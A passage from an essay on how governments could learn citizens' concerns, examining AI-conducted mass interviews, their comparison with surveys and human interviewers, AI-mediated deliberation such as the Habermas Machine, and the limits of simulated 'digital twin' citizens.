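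Citizens can also be wrong about such problems. Volunteers kept sampling many of the same homes, and by August 2017 the 90th percentile had fallen to 7.9, close to the official figures of 7 and 6. Pieper and colleagues write that the state and the EPA had criticised the first results, and that activists attacked the later ones for showing that the water was improving.

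## How do AI-conducted mass interviews work, and how good are the answers?

LeeAnne Walters had to find an engineer in another state before anyone tested Flint's water properly, and long Covid patients ran their own survey because officials were counting other things. A government could have asked these people an open question, but interviewing thousands of people has always been expensive. In an AI-conducted mass interview, a language model holds open-ended interviews with thousands of people and then analyses what they said. The answers are articulated voice, but the interviewer contacts people first, so they don't have to work out which office to approach or find the courage to approach it.

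### From "the clinic is bad" to a reason

Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, has built a tool for such interviews. As Anthropic describes it, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers decide what they want to find out. Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers edit it.
2. Claude interviews each person in that person's own language. It asks the main questions from the guide and makes up follow-up questions to suit the answers.
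3. The system keeps a transcript of each conversation.
4. Claude sorts the transcripts into categories, looks for common themes and picks out quotations.
5. The researchers check and interpret the results.

AI interviews differ from surveys mainly in the follow-up questions of the second step. Suppose a city interviews residents about health care, and a woman says the clinic is bad. Sentiment analysis would record only a negative opinion. The AI interviewer asks what happened the last time she tried to see a doctor. She says the clinic takes phone bookings from eight, and the day's appointments are gone by her break at half past ten. When the interviewer asks why she doesn't ring earlier, she explains that the packing plant where she works makes staff lock their phones away during shifts.

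She has no complaint about the doctors, and the city could help her by letting people book the evening before. The city could hardly have guessed this from the word "bad" or from the clinic's records, which show only that she never makes an appointment.

Both follow-ups, one about a particular occasion and the other about a reason, are standard in sociology. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) included similar ones in the instructions for an AI interviewer that other researchers can use for free. They also instructed it never to suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme".

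### What Claude's users said

Anthropic (2025) first tried its tool on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking platforms, interviewing each for 10 to 15 minutes about using AI at work. The general sample had 1,000 people, and the rest were 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. In the general sample, 69 per cent mentioned that colleagues might think less of them for using AI. When a colleague said they hated AI, one fact-checker said nothing and kept quiet about using it. An employer might have learned from software logs that the fact-checker used AI, but not why they hid it.

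The pilot also allowed a comparison between what people say about their use of AI and what they do. In the interviews, 65 per cent described AI mainly as helping them with their work, while 35 per cent said it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic's records of real Claude conversations showed a more even split, with 47 per cent of tasks in the first group and 49 per cent in the second. The interview figures count people, while the records count tasks, and the two sources cover different users. People may also rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, which the records would not show, or they may like to think they are more in charge than they are. The comparison can't show which source is more accurate.

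The main study followed in December 2025, when Anthropic invited people with Claude accounts to an interview. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, lists the main questions. The interviewer asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step toward that, and whether anyone could develop AI in ways that went against their values.

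Claude put each person's wish into one main category. The largest was doing better work (18.8 per cent), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (13.7 per cent) and help with organising life (13.5 per cent). 81 per cent said that AI had already taken a step towards their wish. People had an average of 2.3 concerns each. The most common were that AI is unreliable (26.7 per cent), that it threatens jobs and the economy (22.3 per cent) and that people will lose control over their own decisions (21.9 per cent).

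Follow-up questions changed some of these results. Many people first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about their families or free time. An office worker in Colombia, for example, valued working faster because it had freed up an evening to cook with their mother.

Claude also rated each person's overall feeling about AI and classed 67 per cent as positive. A sentiment monitor would have reported roughly the same figure, but a single score would have hidden the mixed feelings that many people expressed in the interviews. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it.

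The respondents were volunteers who already used Claude, so they probably liked AI more than most people do. Anthropic acknowledges this, and that asking about hopes first may have made the answers more positive. The company sells the kind of product that people were discussing, and it chose the questions, built the interviewer and used its own model to classify the answers. A transport ministry that interviewed train passengers about trains would be in a similar position.

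### The same subject in a survey

At about the same time, Anthropic ran a conventional survey of Americans called Anthropic Public Record. According to Anthropic (2026), the polling company YouGov drew the respondents from its online panel, with a separate sample for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Most samples had a target of about 1,000 people and had quotas for age, gender, education and race. Anthropic then weighted the answers to match the census.

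| | Interviews | Public Record |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 80,508 Claude users around the world | 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States |
| How they answered | In their own words, which Claude then classified | By choosing from lists, including 17 hopes and 20 possible harms |
| Jobs | 22% raised jobs or the economy as a concern | 64% were at least somewhat worried about job losses |
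| Curing disease | 9% mainly wanted AI to solve problems of society, including disease | 48% put it among their top three hopes |

The survey reached people who don't use AI, whom the interviews could not reach. Its stated margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, but that accounts only for random sampling error. The vaccine surveys of 2021 were off by far more because the people who responded weren't representative.

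The interviewees' enthusiasm for AI explains only part of the gap on jobs. Even among survey respondents who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent were worried about job losses, whereas about 25 per cent of the North Americans in the interviews raised the subject. Most of the gap probably comes from the form of the question. Interviewees had to think of jobs unprompted, while survey respondents saw job loss on a list and counted as worried even if the worry was slight. A government that wanted to know how many people shared a concern would still need the survey, because it includes people who agree with the concern when they see it but wouldn't think to mention it.

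### Compared with human interviewers

Geiecke and Jaravel asked eight sociology doctoral students to grade interview transcripts without telling them who or what had conducted each interview. Four people with training in sociology had conducted the human interviews. The students scored each transcript from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as good as an average human expert. They first compared it with what an expert would do by text chat, then with what an expert would do in person.

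| Interviewer | Compared with an expert using text chat | Compared with an expert meeting the person |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, by text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, by text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average is based on only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the study can't show whether the AI with a voice was better or worse than a human interviewing in person. It does suggest that human interviewers do worse when they have to type.

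Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a human or an AI interviewer for a text interview about asking for help with their studies. The AI was a small open model with 7 billion parameters, much weaker than the best ones available, and the two human interviewers had some training but were not experts. The AI took about 3 seconds to produce each question, while the humans took 39. It asked 31 questions per interview, compared with the humans' 14, and collected 65 per cent more text.

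Two people also rated how specific the answers were, because longer answers aren't necessarily more informative. The human interviews averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the AI interviews 3.6. That difference could be chance, but the sample is so small that the study could have missed a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. The AI malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and in one case producing long irrelevant passages. Guven and colleagues discarded those four interviews and fixed the system.

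Human interviewers make mistakes too. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) examined five AI and six human interviews and found an average of 72 departures from the interviewing guidelines in the AI interviews and 64 in the human ones. Humans accounted for 94 per cent of the lapses in active listening.

For a government, the realistic alternative to an AI interview is often an open text box on a form. Geiecke and Jaravel compared the two by asking 466 Americans what gave their lives meaning. People wrote an average of 460 words in the AI interview and 190 in text boxes. When two sociologists compared pairs of responses, they learned more from the interview in 75 per cent of cases and more from the text box in 2.5 per cent.

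It is less clear that follow-ups have to adapt to the person. A study by Cuevas and colleagues, cited by Geiecke and Jaravel, compared an adaptive AI interviewer with one that asked everybody the same follow-up questions. People preferred the adaptive one, but their answers were no richer by several measures. A fixed question such as "Can you give an example?" may draw out much of the detail, though it would not have led to the locked phones at the packing plant.

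### Candour, skipped questions and drop-outs

Some people find it easier to talk to a machine. A week before France's parliamentary election of June 2024, Geiecke and Jaravel's system interviewed 422 French voters about their choice. Afterwards, 49 per cent said they would prefer an AI for a similar interview in future, 15 per cent preferred a human and the rest didn't mind. Several said the AI did not judge them. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive subjects, such as personal finances and crime, with an AI as with a human.

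In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. But comfort did not always produce better answers. Some participants gave shallower ones because they felt no need to keep a listener interested.

*MimiTalk* (2025) found a similar trade-off. People were franker with the AI about academic dishonesty and unethical uses of AI, but gave human interviewers richer examples, including specific bad experiences. The AI interviews were also more uniform and more optimistic. This is worrying for a government that wants to hear about problems, because it needs the bad experiences in detail. But *MimiTalk* is a year old, and newer models may be better at drawing out those details.

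The interviewers in these studies also had no power over the people they questioned. A tenant who talks freely to a university's AI may be much more careful with the housing office's.

Guven and colleagues gave all the students a button for skipping questions. Five of the 20 in the AI group used it, 22 times in total, and none of the 21 in the human group did. Perhaps the students felt less rude refusing a machine, or perhaps they were tired of its questions. If people skip the subjects that trouble them most, a government will miss the problems it most needs to know about.

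Some people leave AI interviews before the end, so satisfaction ratings come only from those who stayed. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used AI to interview 571 people in Germany about migration. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as a standard survey, but the share who finished differed between the spoken and typed versions. In Anthropic's pilot, 97.6 per cent of participants rated their satisfaction at least 5 out of 7. Such ratings measure whether the interview was pleasant, not whether it recorded people's views correctly. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) makes this distinction about its own results, and describes the richness of the answers and their equivalence to human interviews as untested.

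### When the interviewer steers

An interviewer can prompt people to mention a subject they might not have raised themselves. In the French study, 73 per cent of left-wing voters gave the rejection of other parties as a reason for their choice, which a vote count seemingly could not show. But the researchers had told the AI to find out whether people were voting mainly for one party's ideas or against another's, so it may have raised the subject itself. The instructions for the French interviews also left out the general rule against suggesting answers. The 73 per cent therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 22 per cent for jobs, which people had to bring up unprompted.

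An interview may change people's opinions as well as record them. In the American study of meaning in life, 52 per cent of those who talked to the AI said afterwards that they could clearly identify what gave their lives meaning, compared with 41 per cent of those who filled in text boxes. Geiecke and Jaravel assigned people to the groups at random, so the interview itself probably caused the difference. Talking may have helped people find words for what they already felt, much as it did for the women in Ithaca. It may also have made them surer of an answer they had only just thought of.

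The choice of model also affects the interviews. Shortly before their fieldwork, Wuttke and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5. With the same instructions, GPT-5 lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. New instructions might have solved this. But a city that changed models between annual interviews could mistake the effect of the new model for a shift in its residents' views.

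### What the summary loses

Nobody can read 80,508 interviews in a reasonable time. At five minutes each, it would take one person more than three years of full-time work. Officials will therefore see mostly summaries, and each stage of summarising removes something. The woman at the packing plant might fare like this:

| Stage | What remains |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The phone line opens at eight, her phone is locked away until half past ten, and by then the appointments have gone |
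| One-sentence summary | She finds it hard to get an appointment because of her work |
| Category | "Access to appointments" |
| Report to the mayor | 14 per cent of residents mention access to appointments |

The mayor might respond to the 14 per cent by hiring another doctor, which would help some of these people but not her. An official who wonders what the 14 per cent have in common can still find her reason in the transcript, whereas a sentiment score would leave no record of it.

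Geiecke and Jaravel analyse interviews in two ways. For an overview, a model summarises each interview, and another model reads all the summaries and describes the main themes. This takes seconds, but the model counts poorly and gives somewhat different answers each time. To measure how common a theme is, a model reads one full transcript at a time and decides whether the theme is present. Two research assistants did the same for 38 of the interviews about meaning in life. The assistants often disagreed, with a correlation of 0.75 between their decisions, and the model agreed with them somewhat less, with an average correlation of 0.63.

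The wording of the classifier's task also affects the result. Anthropic's classifier found that 27 per cent of people were worried that AI is unreliable, based on answers to the question about concerns. Another classifier, applied to the whole interview, found the same complaint in connection with making decisions among 37 per cent. Neither figure is wrong, but a minister who saw only one would not know how much it depended on the definition.

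### What interviews can recover

Interviews are most useful when people's behaviour is easy to see but hard to explain. For example, the bank records of people who own no shares could fit a shortage of money, a fear of losing it or a lack of interest. In *Conducting qualitative interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) used AI to ask such people why they don't invest. Geiecke and Jaravel report that many believed that investing means picking good companies and that they would need a lot of knowledge and experience to do it. A government that wanted more people to invest could respond by explaining funds that hold the whole market, while a tax break might do little. The interviewees' answers also helped to predict their choices in a follow-up survey months later.

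People can hold the same opinion for different reasons. Wuttke and colleagues found groups of Germans who had similar attitudes to migration on the usual survey scales but thought about it in markedly different ways. They imagine three people who all want less immigration. One has been struggling to find a flat, another likes his immigrant colleagues but thinks the numbers are unsustainable, and the third adopted the view from her family. Building homes might change the first person's mind but probably not the third's. Stance detection, however accurate, would classify all three as "against".

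Interviews also let people mention things that survey designers might not think to list. In the American interviews, 17 per cent of people named pets as a major source of meaning in life, the same share as named religion. Geiecke and Jaravel doubt that a survey with fixed answers would have included pets. They drew up their categories after reading transcripts, so they could include what people had talked about. Researchers can also use the transcripts to answer questions that come up later. Anthropic has since used a classifier on its interviews to estimate how much more productive AI had made people in different occupations. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes simulated respondents built from interviews with more than 1,000 people.

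None of these studies tested whether interviews can uncover an injustice that has no name yet. An interviewer who asked Louisa, the delicatessen worker in Ithaca, about her last bad shift might well have heard about the drunken students, although she had no term for what they did. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommended them for sensitive subjects and for interviews in which follow-up questions are not crucial. But follow-up questions would be crucial in Louisa's case, and the interviewer would first need a guide that prompted it to ask about her work.

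## What would be missing if a government interviewed everyone?

Suppose a government solved these problems and could give every adult a good AI interview each month. It would have a fairer picture of people's troubles than any complaints desk provides. It might still learn things from petitions and marches that it did not learn from the interviews.

### Who starts the conversation

In Asimov's story, Norman Muller could not raise a subject of his own. A monthly interviewer could avoid that by ending with an open question, such as "What else should the city know?" But a tenant whose ceiling starts leaking the day after her interview would have to wait a month to mention it, and people would wait about 15 days on average to report problems that arise at random times. To avoid these delays, the government could also let people start an interview whenever they like.

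Scheduled interviews and interviews that citizens start themselves would work well together. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 tenants on an estate mention damp in their monthly interviews, and five of them also start an interview about it at midnight. The council learns from the 80 that damp is common, including among people who would never have phoned, and from the five which cases are urgent. But the five are complaining, so a right to start an interview restores articulated voice instead of replacing it, even if an AI listens more patiently than a hotline operator.

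People would still be talking to the government's own interviewer. In Flint, LeeAnne Walters needed an outside engineer because officials were already discounting complaints like hers, and a monthly interview would only have given them another complaint to discount. Answering a scheduled interview also takes little effort or risk, so unlike joining a dangerous march, it doesn't show how much a person would give up to get something changed.

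### Answers that nobody else hears

The tenant's neighbours don't hear what she tells the interviewer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carol rent mouldy flats from the same landlord. Each would withhold rent until he repairs the walls, but only if she or he were at least 90 per cent sure that the other two would too, because the landlord could easily evict one or two of them. The council interviews all three and learns all of this.

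| What the council does next | What each tenant knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only about their own flat | Everyone pays |
| Writes to each of them about all three flats, though one letter in ten goes missing | About all three flats, but not whether the others got their letters | Each is at most 81 per cent sure of the other two (0.9 × 0.9), so everyone pays |
| Reads the letter aloud to them in the courtyard | About all three flats, and that the others have heard it too | All three can withhold rent |

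The council has the same information in every row. Only the reading in the courtyard creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

This affects what the council learns later, because people describe their troubles differently once they know that others share them. Carol may have told the interviewer that the mould is her own fault for drying clothes indoors. If she hears that the flats above and below have it too, she has reason to suspect the wall. An AI could find the same pattern by comparing transcripts, probably sooner than the neighbours would, but Carol won't check the wall unless somebody tells her about the pattern.

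The government could publish what it learns from the interviews, but it would decide what to release and could withhold the rest. Goebbels, for example, had the SD's reports restricted to a few leaders. A march, by contrast, is public whether the ruler likes it or not. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al.) raises a related worry about chatbots. When a newspaper frames a subject misleadingly, its rivals can point this out, but conversations with an AI are private, so people have no common place to notice a bias and object to it. If the council's interviewer asked every tenant about "ventilation habits" instead of damp, each might find the question odd without knowing that everyone else had been asked it.

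People may already have a good idea of what their neighbours care about, however. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) asked 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle to divide 100 points among housing, transport, public safety and public services, once for their own priorities and once for what they thought their community's were. The two sets of answers were very similar. The largest difference was on housing, which they gave 29.0 points themselves and thought others would give 32.8. But these were mostly well-educated people who followed local politics, and a city's general concerns, such as housing, are easier to guess than a particular household's problems, such as mould.

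### Interests that form in company

A government that interviews everyone also assumes that people already have answers to give. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argued in 2025 that people often work out what they want by organising with others. They follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw a public as people who share a problem, recognise it and act together to deal with it. Their main concern is what keeps a democracy stable, but if they are right, some of what a government would like to learn from interviews doesn't exist until people have organised.

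David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) tells the history of one example, the formula that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys. The weight it gives to factors like age and medical history can determine who lives. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families later joined it with different ideas of fairness. After about ten years, they reached a compromise that most of them could accept.

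Interviews at the start could have recorded all of those ideas of fairness, and an AI might have calculated the formula that would upset the fewest people. It would have been much harder to find out which compromise people would accept after years of arguing with one another, because they didn't yet know that themselves. The process took ten years, though, which was a long time for people who needed kidneys to wait for a better rule.

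Their other example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota whose members include Muslim centres, churches, Black barbershops, rural groups and about 500 childcare centres. When the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, ending nationwide protection of abortion rights, the progressive Christians in ISAIAH were furious, while the Muslim coalition, the barbershops and some of the rural members supported the ruling. An interviewer who questioned them that week would have found bitter disagreement over abortion and might reasonably have predicted that the coalition would split.

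It didn't split. The leaders had been meeting regularly for years, and after difficult discussions they decided that what they could win together mattered more. In 2023 ISAIAH was part of a wider coalition that won a large package of social legislation, although its supporters had only a one-seat majority in the state senate. A good interviewer could have asked each member what they would give up to keep the coalition together. But few of them would have needed to think about that before the ruling, and afterwards their answers depended on what the others were prepared to do.

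Both examples are successes that Farrell and Han chose, and the account of ISAIAH comes largely from its former director. Neither can show how far interviews alone would have got. Farrell and Han also accept that organising can go badly wrong, as when civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Their argument is convincing for compromises and priorities, but much less so for plain facts such as the damp in Carol's wall, which doesn't depend on whether she joins a tenants' association.

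### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Others think people can form considered opinions together without belonging to a lasting organisation. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who discuss a question and recommend an answer. She has suggested that AI could help run enough of these discussions for a large part of the population to take part.

The best-known attempt to build such a tool is the "Habermas Machine" from Google DeepMind, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like this:

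1. The members of a group write down their opinions on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on.
3. A second model predicts how strongly the members would endorse each draft, and the system picks a promising one.
4. The members criticise the statement, and the system revises it to take account of their criticisms.

The team tested it in 2023 on a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, 2026). More than 56 per cent preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the revised statements mentioned minority objections (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026).

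This partly answers Farrell and Han, because a statement that a group has criticised and revised may contain a position that nobody held at the start. They themselves call the machine "genuinely new" and think it might help organised groups find common purpose. However, endorsing a statement in an experiment commits nobody to anything, whereas ISAIAH's members had to keep working together.

Volpe objects that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas didn't treat consensus as the goal of deliberation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defends the machine by pointing out that its statements are only proposals, which participants can change or reject. A government that wanted to know what people think would benefit from reading their criticisms as well as the agreed text, since a statement everyone can accept may reveal little about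 what each person minds most.

Private conversation with an AI doesn't seem to have the same effect as group discussion. *America in One Room*, a 2019 experiment, brought 526 American voters together to read balanced briefings and discuss policy. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people each discussed questions from that event with a language model for about ten minutes, and their answers moved by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10. The conversations also left people slightly further apart. The standard deviation of their opinions rose by 0.11, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 at the original event. These differences are small, but they suggest that a government that interviews people separately can't find out what they would think after talking to each other.

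It may also be hard to get everyone to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. However, they were judging the idea without having seen what such a system produces.

### Simulated citizens

A 15-minute monthly interview would take each person three hours a year, and group discussions would take much longer. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI has made the mediator faster without reducing the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. A government might be tempted to go further and interview people only once, then use a model to predict their later answers.

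*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* tested how well a language model could answer for people after reading interviews with them. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. They compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

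| Basis of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts were hardly better than assuming that everybody gives the most common answer, while the interview added about nine points. The model sometimes found an answer in the transcript and sometimes inferred one, for example that a participant who mentioned being a full-time student had no supervisor at work. With a random fifth of the transcript, it still matched 67.1 per cent of answers.

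The interviews did not help predict what the same people would do in games played for real money, where the model did no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from reconstructing 12 behavioural studies with "digital twins", models that each imitate one real person. The twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment but gave little information about who would differ from the average. A government could perhaps use them to estimate how a new benefit rule would affect people in general, but it would learn little about which people the rule would harm.

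Digital twins may also understate the difficulties people have. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins' answers showed more knowledge and rationality than those of real people. A twin of the woman at the packing plant might answer as if she understood the clinic's booking rules perfectly and had no difficulty with them.

Predicting a change of mind is even harder. Even the real participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers after two weeks, and the figures can't show how many had changed their minds and how many had answered carelessly. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, therefore studied a case where opinions are known to have shifted. They had five language models imitate the 526 voters from *America in One Room* and answer questions before and after reading the balanced briefings.

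The real voters had become less hostile to the opposing party by 0.21 points out of 10. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile. DeepSeek V3's voters hardly changed, and the other three models' voters became less hostile by five to seven times as much as the real voters. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1's voters became 0.75 points friendlier, which is hard to interpret as a response to an argument.

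The test was somewhat unfair to the models, because the real voters had met and talked to each other, and the models had only 13 facts about each person, such as age, party and income. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and let them debate. In the main experiment, groups of six simulated Koreans discussed a policy for three rounds, and between 35 and 50 per cent of the participants changed sides. The researchers then ran the debates again without showing the agents what the others had written. In five of the six models tested, the groups reached almost the same result, which means that much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on the other participants.

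Jang and colleagues also built agents from the survey records of 498 people questioned for a real deliberative poll in 2017, about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped, but the researchers had turned it off in the models, and none of these tests of changing opinions used agents built from two-hour interviews. Better simulations may well come closer. Meanwhile, Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to bring up arguments and perspectives, which a government could then put to real people.

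An interview leaves out whatever happens to the person afterwards, and a better model could not supply that information. If the government interviews Carol in January and her boiler breaks in March, the simulation of her will still be based on a warm flat.

### What happens to the answers

People who take the trouble to complain usually want something done. A government that interviewed everyone might satisfy them without doing anything, at least for a while, and the study of the 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle suggests how. After the first survey, Yan and colleagues gave the residents VoicesView, a tool that finds and summarises comments other residents have made at council meetings, with links to the recordings. Participants typically spent about seven minutes actively using it and answered a second survey around two days later.

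The share of respondents who felt that their voice was heard in local decisions rose from 28 to 46 per cent. But they were hardly any more likely to believe that the council responds to what people want. The share who thought speakers at meetings can influence the council was 49 per cent before and 51 per cent after. Yan and colleagues had expected little change in this belief because the tool didn't show how councillors had voted.

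The study had no comparison group, so the first survey may have caused some of the increase. If the increase is real, it casts doubt on using such feelings to measure how well a government listens, because the participants had only read what other people had said and the council had learned nothing new from them. Some participants evidently noticed what was missing. When asked what a future tool should provide, 14 wanted to know what the council had decided or done, and one wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions."

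Interviewing everyone would not ensure that the government used the answers. Eric Gordon, who has spent nearly twenty years helping local governments consult residents, writes in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (2026) that once officials have gathered people's views, they are often "not inclined to do anything with it". He says that holding a meeting brings them political power, while analysing the results brings very little. They also fear that if they listen, people will hold them to account for more than they can deliver. This is one man's experience, and he gives no figures for how often it happens.

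AI can make the analysis cheap, but it doesn't remove councillors' worries about re-election. A council that ignores 300 comment cards could just as easily ignore a million transcripts. People would eventually notice and might start giving the interviewer short, useless answers, much as Bulgarians stopped writing to offices that didn't help them. A protest is harder to ignore because other people can see it. A governing AI wouldn't worry about re-election, but it would act on an interview only if its aims gave it a reason to.

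Gordon also describes how Evanston, Illinois, handled its data differently. In 2022 the city received health figures showing that life expectancy in its Fifth Ward, a mostly Black neighbourhood, was 16 years below the city's average. Before publishing the figures, the city invited residents to review them together, question them and add what they knew about the area. Gordon reports that residents were then generally willing to work with the city on the problem, instead of suspecting the figures and the government's motives.
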